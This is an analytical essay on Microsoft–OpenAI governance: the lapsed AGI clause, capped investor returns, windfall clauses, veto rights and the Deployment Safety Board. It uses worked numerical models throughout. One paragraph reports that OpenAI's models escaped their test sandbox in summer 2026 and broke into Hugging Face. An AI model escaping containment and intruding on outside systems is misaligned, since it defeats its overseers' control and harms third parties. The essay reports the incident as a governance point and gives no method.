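OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI. The evidence that the clause is gone is the statement that revenue payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause was dead, as did Field (2026) in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. Ars Technica more cautiously called it an apparent reference to the clause. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, concluded that the agreement would now run through 2032 no matter what. These writers were largely interpreting the same announcement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if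 they had separate sources. They are probably right, though, because a licence with a fixed end date and payments that do not depend on technical progress leave very little for an AGI trigger to change.

OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether Microsoft still has rights to research IP until 2030, or whether the compute thresholds still apply. The thresholds were supposed to last until OpenAI declared AGI. If the amendment left them in place, they could now continue until the agreement expires.

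*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published on 28 July 2026, almost certainly describes the April amendment rather than a new one. It says the companies had revised their partnership "again", but it cites no new document and its terms are the same as April's: the non-exclusive licence through 2032, the freedom to use other clouds and the capped payments through 2030.

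| Version | Definition of AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft would lose | What Microsoft would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board, by later accounts | Rights to AGI | Pre-AGI technology |
| January 2023 | Reportedly also a profit test of about $100 billion | OpenAI's board | Access to later models, though one source disputed this | Existing models |
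| October 2025, reaffirmed February 2026 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, research IP, revenue share | Models and products through 2032, including post-AGI models |
| April 2026 | None mentioned | Apparently nobody | Apparently nothing | Non-exclusive licence through 2032, capped revenue share through 2030 |

### The power to declare AGI as an option

OpenAI's power to declare AGI was an option in the financial sense, meaning a right that its holder may use but does not have to. An example with invented numbers shows how this option affected both companies.

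Suppose that a successful declaration is worth $50 billion to OpenAI, because it no longer shares revenue and can license its technology to others. Suppose also that declaring AGI starts a dispute with Microsoft that costs OpenAI $20 billion whether it wins or loses, through legal fees, delayed fundraising and worse relations with its main cloud supplier. If *p* is the probability that the declaration stands, declaring AGI pays when

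*p* × 50 > 20, or *p* > 0.4.

With a 60 percent chance of success, OpenAI expects to gain $30 billion and spend $20 billion, for a net gain of $10 billion. With a 30 percent chance, it loses $5 billion on average. It breaks even at 40 percent, so a declaration with a chance between 40 and 50 percent is profitable on average even though it will probably fail. The calculation includes the state of the technology only through its effect on *p*, and it does not include the technology's danger.

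When the board alone decided, *p* was high for any declaration it could defend in good faith, so OpenAI had a reason to declare early. An independent panel protects Microsoft by lowering *p* for a premature declaration, but a quick panel can also make disputes cheaper. If the cost falls from $20 billion to $5 billion, declaring pays whenever *p* exceeds 10 percent, so OpenAI may have reason to declare even when *p* is low. If OpenAI waits, better models raise *p*, but the gain shrinks as Microsoft's rights approach expiry.

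Microsoft has the opposite incentive. If it stands to lose the same $50 billion, and a legal challenge would reduce *p* from 90 to 60 percent, the challenge is worth $15 billion to Microsoft. Microsoft would gain financially from contesting the declaration if doing so cost less than that, even if its own engineers thought that AGI had arrived.

This makes it hard to trust either company's public statements about AGI while the clause was in force. On the BG2 podcast, Gerstner noted that Nadella had just told investors that nobody was close to AGI, while Altman had sounded more optimistic. Both may have been sincere, but each man's position also suited his company. Both had also played down the concept of AGI. As The Decoder pointed out, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before signing a contract that depended on it.

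An option can be valuable even if nobody uses it. At a *p* of 60 percent, declaring AGI is worth $10 billion to OpenAI. Microsoft expects to lose $30 billion from the declaration, or $50 billion if the dispute also costs it $20 billion. Both companies are therefore better off if Microsoft pays OpenAI between $10 billion and $50 billion to cancel the clause. The $40 billion difference is what they save by avoiding the dispute. Companies are likely to trade away a clause like this, and the people who would have benefited from its safety effects have no say in the deal.

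The April amendment looks like such a trade. It ended Microsoft's exclusivity and capped the revenue payments, so OpenAI immediately got much of what a verified declaration would have brought. Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration would cut the payments short. In Stratechery's view, OpenAI was willing to give up its revenue from Azure for some years because it saw such a large opportunity in Amazon's cloud. None of the published explanations for the change involve safety.

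### Why a panel would have struggled

If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2026, the panel would have faced contradictory evidence. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. In September, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7 percent with the standard software of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. It scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the result to the surrounding software (the harness). But the contract defined AGI as a "system", so OpenAI could have argued that this included the software around the model and that the higher score was the relevant one.

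Even the higher score would not have shown whether the model met the contract's definition of AGI, because that definition concerned economically valuable work, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) found that the public evidence on GPT-6 Astra showed a major advance in skills such as computer use and rapid learning, but did not show that it outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. A panel would have needed evidence about nursing, plumbing, accounting and most other occupations to verify a declaration of AGI.

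The panel would also have had to decide which work to count. Suppose that physical work makes up 40 percent of the economy by wages and that a model outperforms people at three-quarters of the rest. The model then outperforms people at 45 percent of all work, which is less than "most". If the panel counts only desk work, the figure is 75 percent and the model qualifies as AGI. Small changes in wording can also shift the standard. Fortune's paraphrase of OpenAI's public definition refers to "cognitive tasks" and requires performance "as well or better than a human", while the 2019 contract refers to all economically valuable work and requires the system to outperform humans. Billions of dollars could depend on this difference. The panel would also have had to choose which humans to compare the model with, since a model may beat the average programmer long before it beats the best.

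People inside the industry do not agree either. In September 2026 Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Bauschard pointed out that OpenAI made no official declaration of AGI when it released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that this had not happened.

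No court has helped clarify the term either. The Information reported that AGI "eluded direct discussion" at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury that the case was about broken promises and stopped both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

### Was the clause ever a safeguard?

The argument for the clause is that no single company should own AGI commercially. OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, and a licence that included AGI would have given it to a company that answers to its shareholders. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined how the clause might work alongside the cap on investors' returns. In his scenario, OpenAI's nonprofit board pays the investors what it owes them, says "bye" and goes back to running the company for humanity's benefit. Levine was joking, but he gave a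 fair description of what the arrangement allowed.

The clause took AGI away from Microsoft but left it with OpenAI, which is also a single company. It protected the public only to the extent that OpenAI's nonprofit board would manage AGI better than Microsoft would. It also created no duty to share the benefits, so OpenAI could have sold AGI the day it was declared and kept more of the revenue.

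Altman has also given a reason to doubt that OpenAI would have used the clause in this way. He said on the BG2 podcast that if OpenAI had superintelligence tomorrow, it would still want Microsoft's help in getting the product to people. He may have been being polite in front of his largest investor, but this would be an odd remark from someone who saw the clause as a way to keep such a system out of Microsoft's hands.

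AI systems can also become dangerous before they reach AGI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brockman discussed the incident in his Stratechery interview. OpenAI had not declared AGI at the time. The clause had apparently ended by then, but it would have made no difference even if it had still been in force, because it never governed how OpenAI tested or released its models.

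There is a stronger case that the former bar on Microsoft pursuing AGI independently reduced risk. It may have slowed a very rich company's entry into the race to build AGI and so eased the pressure on other developers. This is hard to establish because Microsoft might have preferred to rely on OpenAI anyway, and Google, Anthropic and others kept competing throughout. The companies lifted the bar in October 2025, while the AGI clause was still in force, and gave up whatever benefit it had.

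Dropping the clause arguably removed a safeguard. The panel would have been an independent body with a contractual role in judging how capable a frontier model was, and such bodies are rare. A verified declaration of AGI would also have stopped OpenAI's newest research methods from passing to a second company. Microsoft's rights now appear not to depend on how powerful the models become.

But the panel could not start an inquiry, neither company had promised to publish the panel's reasoning, and Microsoft would have kept the models whatever the panel decided. By 2026, at least, the clause is better seen as a bargaining chip that OpenAI exchanged for the freedom to sell on Amazon's cloud. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever delayed, changed or withheld a model because of it. Most of the protection the clause might have given the public disappeared in October 2025, when the companies extended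 Microsoft's licence to post-AGI models. That change received less attention than the clause's formal end.

Removing the clause may have made it easier to talk honestly about AGI. When OpenAI's president, Brockman, said "we're there" in September 2026, he was expressing an opinion that could have become evidence in a dispute with Microsoft had he said it a year earlier.

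## Do capped returns make investors more cautious?

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI capped the returns of its investors, including Microsoft. Each could earn up to an agreed amount, and anything above that belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit. A cap can encourage caution because it gives investors less reason to take large risks for returns they could not keep, but only if they can get close to the cap without taking such risks. OpenAI's early caps were so high that they discouraged only bets with a very small chance of an enormous payoff. The caps had begun to matter by 2025, when OpenAI removed them.

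### The 2019 design

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it had no shares to sell. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise money for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) described the company as "capped-profit". Investors and employees could receive returns up to a cap. Returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company.

OpenAI's first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so, as TechCrunch pointed out, a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap took effect. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* lists several early investors from an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation put in $50 million each, the University of Michigan $20 million, a Y Combinator fund $10 million and the trust of Paul Buchheit $3 million.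 At 100 times, their combined $133 million could have earned $13.3 billion. Michigan's target in the exhibit was $2 billion, which matches the multiple OpenAI had announced.

Later investors negotiated their own caps, and OpenAI expected the multiples to fall as it made progress. Microsoft was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors.

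OpenAI's investors also had different priority for payment. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* puts the earliest investors and employees first, then Microsoft, and gives the nonprofit the remainder. 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan's $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) likewise reports that Michigan ranked ahead of Microsoft. OpenAI hoped the nonprofit's remainder would far exceed the total it owed the others.

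The 2019 documents also addressed conflicts of interest through control rights. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter ahead of their returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts.

### How a cap changes the choice between projects

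An investor with a share *s* of a company worth *V*, and a cap of *C*, receives

min(*s* × *V*, *C*),

which means the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose that one person owns the whole company, so that *s* is 1, and has to choose between two projects. The safe one is worth 100. The risky one is worth 300 or nothing, with equal chances.

| Owner's cap | Safe project | Risky project, on average | Owner prefers |
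|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150 | Risky |
| 1,000 | 100 | 150 | Risky |
| 120 | 100 | 60 | Safe |

With a cap of 120, the owner gives up 180 of the 300 if the gamble succeeds and still gets nothing if it fails. A cap of 1,000 has no effect, because neither project can reach it. The owner's preference switches at a cap of 200, where the gamble's expected payoff, half of 200, equals the safe 100.

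If a risky course has even odds of success, a cap of 100 times the investment encourages caution only when the safe course would return more than 50 times the investment. Few investors in a young company expect that. A high cap can still discourage very long shots. A 1 percent chance of a 1,000-fold return is worth 10 times the investment on average without a cap, but only the amount invested with a 100-fold cap.

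The cap discourages good risks as well as bad ones. In the example, the risky project is worth more on average, so it is the better project if its failure harms nobody else, but the owner with a cap of 120 still rejects it.

Returns above a cap also have to go to someone, and that changes the recipient's incentives. Suppose early investors receive the first 50, a later investor receives the next 70, and a nonprofit receives the rest.

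| Claimant | Safe project | Risky project succeeds | Risky project, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early investors, up to 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Later investor, up to 70 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| Nonprofit, the rest | 0 | 180 | 90 |

Both groups of investors now prefer the safe project, while the nonprofit earns nothing unless the company gambles and wins. In OpenAI's case, the nonprofit's board controlled the company, so the party with the strongest financial reason to gamble had the final say. The design depended on the nonprofit's directors caring about more than money.

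### Harm to outsiders

Suppose failure of the risky project also costs strangers 400. The project is then worth 150 − 200 = −50 on average to everyone together. An uncapped owner still values it at 150, because limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested. The owner with a cap of 120 makes the right choice here, but only by luck, because that owner also ignores the 400.

Suppose instead that the owner can rush the safe project by skipping some testing. The rushed version pays the owner 110 for certain, but it has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that costs strangers 5,000, which they cannot recover from the company. With a cap of 120, the owner takes the extra 10 and imposes an average loss of 500 on others. The cap has no effect because rushing does not make the owner's income riskier. Many dangerous decisions about AI may be more like this than like a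 bet on a 300-point prize. For example, a developer that releases a model a month early simply gets its revenue sooner.

### Microsoft's target of $92 billion

The target redemption amount in Microsoft's January 2023 memo was $92 billion, about 7 times the $13 billion Microsoft had committed, which fits Altman's "single digits". The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* calls the figure a projection, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a goal, but in the contract it worked as a ceiling. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that profits left over after the investors had received their targets went to the nonprofit, as reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

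The ceiling moved, though, because the yearly increases of 20 percent from 2025 came on top of inflation and continued until OpenAI paid it off. (The Information and The Economist had reported the 20 percent increase in 2023, but OpenAI had not acknowledged it.) After four increases the target would have been

$92 billion × 1.2⁴ ≈ $191 billion,

or nearly 15 times the investment, before inflation. If prices also rose by 3 percent a year, it would have been about $215 billion.

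A rising cap stops binding once it overtakes the investor's uncapped share. If that share is worth *R* times the cap today, and the company's value grows at a rate *g* each year, the cap stops binding after

*t* = ln *R* / ln(1.2 / (1 + *g*)) years.

Microsoft's stake at the October 2025 recapitalisation was worth about $135 billion, or 1.47 times the original $92 billion, which gives a rough value for *R*. If OpenAI's value had then stayed flat, the cap would have stopped binding after about 2 years. With growth of 10 percent a year it would have taken about 4.4 years, and with growth of 20 percent or more it would never have happened. (Inflation adjustments would shorten these times.)

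OpenAI's valuation grew far faster than that, from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026. In May, 24/7 Wall St. put Microsoft's stake at more than $228 billion. One or two increases would have raised the target to only $110 billion or $132 billion, so a cap would still have cost Microsoft a great deal.

The caps would also have limited the first investors' returns. Khosla Ventures, whose cap was $5 billion, invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which gave it a share of about 5 percent. Without dilution from later share sales, it would reach its cap when OpenAI was worth $100 billion. If later sales had halved Khosla's share, the threshold would be $200 billion, still well below OpenAI's 2025 valuation.

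Microsoft's capped claim grew by 20 percent a year, so Microsoft could wait comfortably for its returns. But the first increase alone added $18.4 billion to what OpenAI had to pay before the nonprofit received its remainder. This gave the nonprofit a financial reason to hurry, although a safety measure should discourage haste.

The cap also covered only one of the ways in which Microsoft could profit. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire quotes, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, noted that the cap exceeded the size of 90 percent of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". Hood expected Azure revenue to far exceed any capped return if OpenAI succeeded. There was a strategic motive as well. In an April 2022 email that Musk's lawyers showed the jury, Nadella worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM, a company that let a supplier capture the most valuable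 part of its business. No cap on investment returns reduces that kind of motive. (The limit on OpenAI's revenue payments, which the companies agreed in April 2026, is a separate term.)

When Musk's lawyer wrote up $92 billion in court, suggesting it was a generous return, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reasonably told him that he should also write "zero" or "negative". Microsoft had no assurance in 2019 or 2023 that its returns would come near the cap, so the cap gave it little reason for caution at the time. No investor is publicly known to have urged OpenAI to slow down because its own gains were limited.

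### What replaced the caps

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would end its capped-profit structure, partly under pressure from investors, and it completed the change on 28 October 2025. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on returns. A September memorandum between OpenAI and Microsoft had set Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent, which new investment diluted to 27 percent.

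The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares and rights to additional shares, which replaced its claim on returns above the cap. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the shares at $140.2 billion and the rights at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on what OpenAI was worth. Schizer testified that the targets under the 2023 terms added up to $275 billion. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, 100 times the $60.8 million value that the agreement gave its intellectual property. The nonprofit would also have received everything above $275 billion. The table compares the nonprofit's claim under the 2023 terms with a 26 percent stake, on the assumption that OpenAI paid out its whole value at once.

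| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit under the 2023 targets | Nonprofit with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion, near the middle of Morgan Stanley's estimate for Microsoft | At most $6 billion | $39 billion |
| $353 billion, Goldman Sachs's estimate for OpenAI | $84 billion | $92 billion |
| $500 billion, implied by the October 2025 deal | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| $852 billion, March 2026 valuation | $583 billion | $222 billion |

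The two arrangements are worth the same to the nonprofit at a company valuation of about $363 billion. Both banks' estimates, which GeekWire found in court filings, were lower, so the shares looked better for the nonprofit during the negotiations. At the price investors actually paid, the old claim looks much better.

The comparison makes the old claim look better than it was in some ways. It leaves out the Foundation's rights to further shares and the claims of anyone who invested after 2023, and new investors might not have valued OpenAI at $500 billion with the caps in place. The yearly increases in the targets would also have reduced the nonprofit's remainder. If all the targets had risen by 20 percent four times, the break-even value would have been about $754 billion. But the table also leaves out the chance of further growth, which made the old claim worth something even when OpenAI's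 value was below $275 billion.

OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, defended the change in court, saying that the new company could attract a broad range of investors, which lowered the risk of failing at the mission. In the October 2025 announcement, quoted by Fortune, he also argued that the nonprofit's stake would gain value as OpenAI succeeded and so fund more philanthropy. The nonprofit's old claim would also have gained value with OpenAI's success, but only after OpenAI had covered the targets. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not oppose the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the state had won concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets.

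According to Fortune, critics argued that the restructuring could send profits meant for charity to investors, founders and employees. Schizer also objected to the earlier terms, under which the nonprofit's target was only about 2 percent of the $275 billion. Microsoft's target was 15 times as large, and Schizer doubted that Microsoft's contribution had been 15 times as important. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff complained that a rich foundation that does not develop AGI itself has little to do with the nonprofit Musk helped to found.

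The Foundation has pledged $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, but it received its shares only in late October of that year, so the low figure is weak evidence about its future spending. Still, a pledge leaves more to the Foundation's discretion than a contractual claim does.

### Sharing gains and discouraging gambles

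The debate over OpenAI's recapitalisation was mostly about who gets the money. Even a very high cap can affect that. If OpenAI had become worth many trillions of dollars, a 100-fold cap would have sent most of the first investors' gains to the nonprofit. But to discourage gambling, a cap has to be close to what an investor could earn by being careful, and a cap that low makes it hard to raise money for an unproven technology.

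In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI justified the caps only as a way to share gains, describing them as a step towards making sure that most of the value it created would benefit everyone. It relied on the nonprofit's control to put safety ahead of returns. Calling the caps a failed safety device therefore judges them by a purpose that OpenAI did not claim.

An ordinary shareholding can share gains without changing how cautious investors are. If a nonprofit owns 26 percent of the company in the example, the other shareholders get 74 from the safe project and an average of 111 from the risky one, so they still prefer the risky one. The nonprofit gets 26 from the safe project and an average of 39 from the risky one, compared with 0 and 90 under the capped structure. The recapitalisation therefore removed a reason for investors to be careful, but it also weakened the nonprofit's financial reason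 to gamble.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is an AI developer's promise to give away a large share of any extremely high profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), mainly to distribute the benefits of AI more fairly. Unlike a cap on one investor's return, it applies to the developer's own profits, and rival developers can all sign it. A developer that considers such profits unlikely gives up little by signing in advance.

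In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether the promise could also make a race between developers safer. They adapted a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, the probability of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much firms mind losing. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's safe victory is half as bad as a disaster.

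Suppose that the firms know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, and can then expect slightly less than *s* − Δ. By accepting defeat it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader stays ahead if accepting defeat is at least as good, so the safest level it can afford is

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

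With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and there is a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Now let the firms promise a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. They value that money somewhat less than profits they keep. Bova and colleagues measure the difference with a "donation enmity", written here as *d*. If *d* is 0.2, a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to the firm. Because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins, losing hurts less, and enmity falls to

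*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

If the firms promise half the prize, enmity in the example falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.4 to about 0.65, even though it gives away half of its winnings. If the firms promise about 65 percent, safety rises to 1.

Bova and colleagues found that firms often gain from such a clause even before they know who is ahead. In their baseline case, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, both gain from promising the entire prize if *d* is at most about 0.4. Without the clause, their formula gives a 23 percent risk of disaster in this case. More competitors or greater enmity make the race more dangerous and the clause more attractive. Once the firms know their positions, some version of the clause benefits all of them whenever *d* is 0.5 or less, except when the leader is far enough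 ahead to be fully safe already.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs it, that there is a single winner, and that firms trade speed directly against safety. The model also assumes that a disaster wipes out every firm's payoff, which gives firms a powerful reason to avoid one. A real company might survive an accident whose harm falls on outsiders, and the model leaves out this problem, which limited liability creates.

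Enforcement is another weakness. Bova and colleagues show that firms rarely want to abandon the clause during the race, because the race would become more dangerous again without it. That reason disappears after the race, when the winner has already won safely. In the example with a 65 percent promise, the winner would gain a further 0.13 by keeping all the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and the 2021 model does not solve this problem. Its results support trying to design a windfall clause, but they are not evidence that the winner would comply with one.

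No frontier developer appears to have adopted a windfall clause. OpenAI's 2019 structure resembled one because it assigned excess profits to a nonprofit, but it applied to only one company and ended before OpenAI had paid out anything close to a windfall.

The nearest current plan is a fund that Anthropic announced in October 2026. Anthropic would commit 5 percent of its shares to it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's board could add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a base level. At the time, the plan still needed stockholders' approval, and Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund. Anthropic expects the fund and earlier pledges by its founders and staff to bring the share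 of its stock going to the public good to roughly 20 percent, according to a passage quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI both present sharing their wealth as a response to the job disruption that AI could cause (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). A flat 5 percent stake would not make Anthropic's other shareholders more cautious, because it reduces their gains from careful and reckless projects by the same proportion. The possible additions to the stake are closer to a windfall clause, since they would take a larger share if the company were more successful, but the board may decide not to make them.

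## Did investors' veto rights make OpenAI safer?

There is little evidence that investors' veto rights made OpenAI safer. From 2019 Microsoft could block mergers, restructurings and payouts at OpenAI, but none of its known consent rights covered the training, testing or release of a model. No investor appears to have used a contractual right to delay an OpenAI release on safety grounds. Microsoft had more influence through its computing power, its IP licence and its ability to hire OpenAI's staff. In November 2023 these made it hard for OpenAI's board to keep Altman out after dismissing him.

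### What Microsoft could block

Microsoft's main veto came with its first $1 billion investment. According to a June 2019 OpenAI memo that GeekWire found among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit, "Major Decisions" included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These needed approval from limited partners (the investors in OpenAI LP) who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. The other investors, whose combined contribution works out to about $176 million, could neither approve a decision without Microsoft nor block one that Microsoft supported.

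Judge Gonzalez Rogers described the other contracts in a court order of 15 January 2026, which sent most of Musk's remaining claims to trial and set out the undisputed facts. According to the order, published by FindLaw as *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants*, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a joint development agreement in July 2019. Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and would be the only cloud supplier to both the nonprofit and the for-profit company. It also received an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI could not make open source during that year.

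| Date | What Microsoft received | What it could block | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Approval of "Major Decisions" | Changes of structure, distributions, mergers, dissolution | GeekWire |
| 2019 | Exclusive supply of cloud computing | Use of other cloud providers | FindLaw |
| 2019 | Exclusive licence to one model for a year | Open-sourcing of that model during the year | FindLaw |
| March 2021 | Wider rights to commercialise OpenAI's IP | No new veto recorded | FindLaw |
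| January 2023 | Wider IP rights again | No new veto recorded | FindLaw |

The approval right therefore predates Microsoft's $10 billion investment of January 2023, and Microsoft still held it in 2025.

The order does not mention two other rights that people have attributed to Microsoft: a right to end the 2019 deal if OpenAI replaced its chief executive, and a 2021 veto over open-sourcing. The order summarises long contracts, so the omission is only weak evidence that these rights did not exist. But the first right would have been Microsoft's most direct leverage in November 2023, and GeekWire's account of that weekend, which draws on text messages and depositions, does not mention Microsoft threatening to use it. The 2021 veto may be a garbled version of the one-year ban from 2019.

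None of these descriptions mentions safety. The ban on open-sourcing could have improved safety, because a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take it back. But the ban covered only one model and ended after a year, however dangerous that model was. It was evidently meant to keep Microsoft's licence exclusive.

A veto over company structure can also help safety, even if the contract doesn't mention safety. For example, Microsoft could have vetoed a merger with a reckless rival. But most of the risk comes from what a developer trains, how long it tests its models and when it releases them, and the Major Decisions that GeekWire lists include none of these.

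### The promise to assist a rival

In one case, an investor's veto appears to have undercut a safety commitment. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, had argued for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. Under the clause, if another developer came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing and give that developer its resources. According to Tech Brew, Amodei's notes show that the clause was his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger.

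Tech Brew's account is second-hand and the notes give only Amodei's side, but it fits the OpenAI memo, which lists mergers among the Major Decisions. The promise matters because developers in a close race have a reason to cut corners on safety. In the racing model that Bova and colleagues adapted, a leader can take more safety precautions when its nearest rival is further behind, and the pressure to cut corners disappears if that rival drops out.

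Microsoft had good commercial reasons to refuse such a merger. Google was likely to be ahead of OpenAI in 2019, and Google's lead was one reason Microsoft invested. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Nadella and Bill Gates in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" when he compared Google's and Microsoft's ability to train models. Microsoft had invested $1 billion partly to catch up with Google, so it was unlikely to let OpenAI hand its resources over to Google.

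The promise still had value despite the veto. OpenAI could have stopped training new models and advised the other developer, and neither step is on GeekWire's list of Major Decisions. But a merger, the most complete form of assistance, would have needed the consent of a company that stood to lose from it.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was the closest the partnership came to a joint check on releases. In a document for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had set up the board's review process in 2021, well before any regulator required one. They had also agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go through a review before its first release or before either company built it into other products.

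Staff from both companies prepared documents for the review, drawing on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience. The documents recorded the risks staff had identified and how they had measured and addressed them. They could include results from adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and from evaluations by outsiders. The board reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4.

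In the invented clause's terms from the start of this subject, the thresholds were the trigger and the board was the verifier, but Microsoft's description of the process includes no consequence, such as a power to block a release. The description also does not name the board's members, specify the thresholds, explain what happened if the two companies disagreed, or give an example of a review that delayed or changed a model.

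Microsoft then separately reviewed each product that used the model. For Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, testers tried to break the system before a limited preview. Microsoft added filters and limited the length of conversations, because long ones tended to drift. It needed no contractual right to do this, since it could decline to launch its own product. But declining would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing the same model through ChatGPT.

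In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees publicly criticized the company's attitude to risk. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked in its governance division. As Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes, his one specific complaint concerned Bing, where some of his colleagues thought Microsoft had launched an updated GPT-4 before testing it properly. Microsoft had reportedly released the model in a test in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, which the company denied at the time. Platformer found the employees' charges thin, but noted that confidentiality agreements may have prevented them from giving details.

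If the complaint was right, the investor that was supposed to check OpenAI had itself bypassed the check. Microsoft already had the technology under its licence, so OpenAI could have prevented this only by suing its largest investor or withholding later models.

Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, alleged a separate lapse at OpenAI itself. He said Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that Molo's account was true, so his testimony is not evidence for it.

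### November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Schizer explained to the jury that choosing and, if necessary, dismissing the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's main duties. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the board did not consult it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, called to warn Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

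The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Natasha McCauley, a director, later testified that the board's concerns included resistance to oversight and lies. A year earlier, she and another director, Helen Toner, had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley also said the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. The episode is a test of whether the board could exercise its authority at all, because the dismissal was not a decision to stop a particular model.

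Microsoft could affect the outcome in three ways, none of which depended on a vote.

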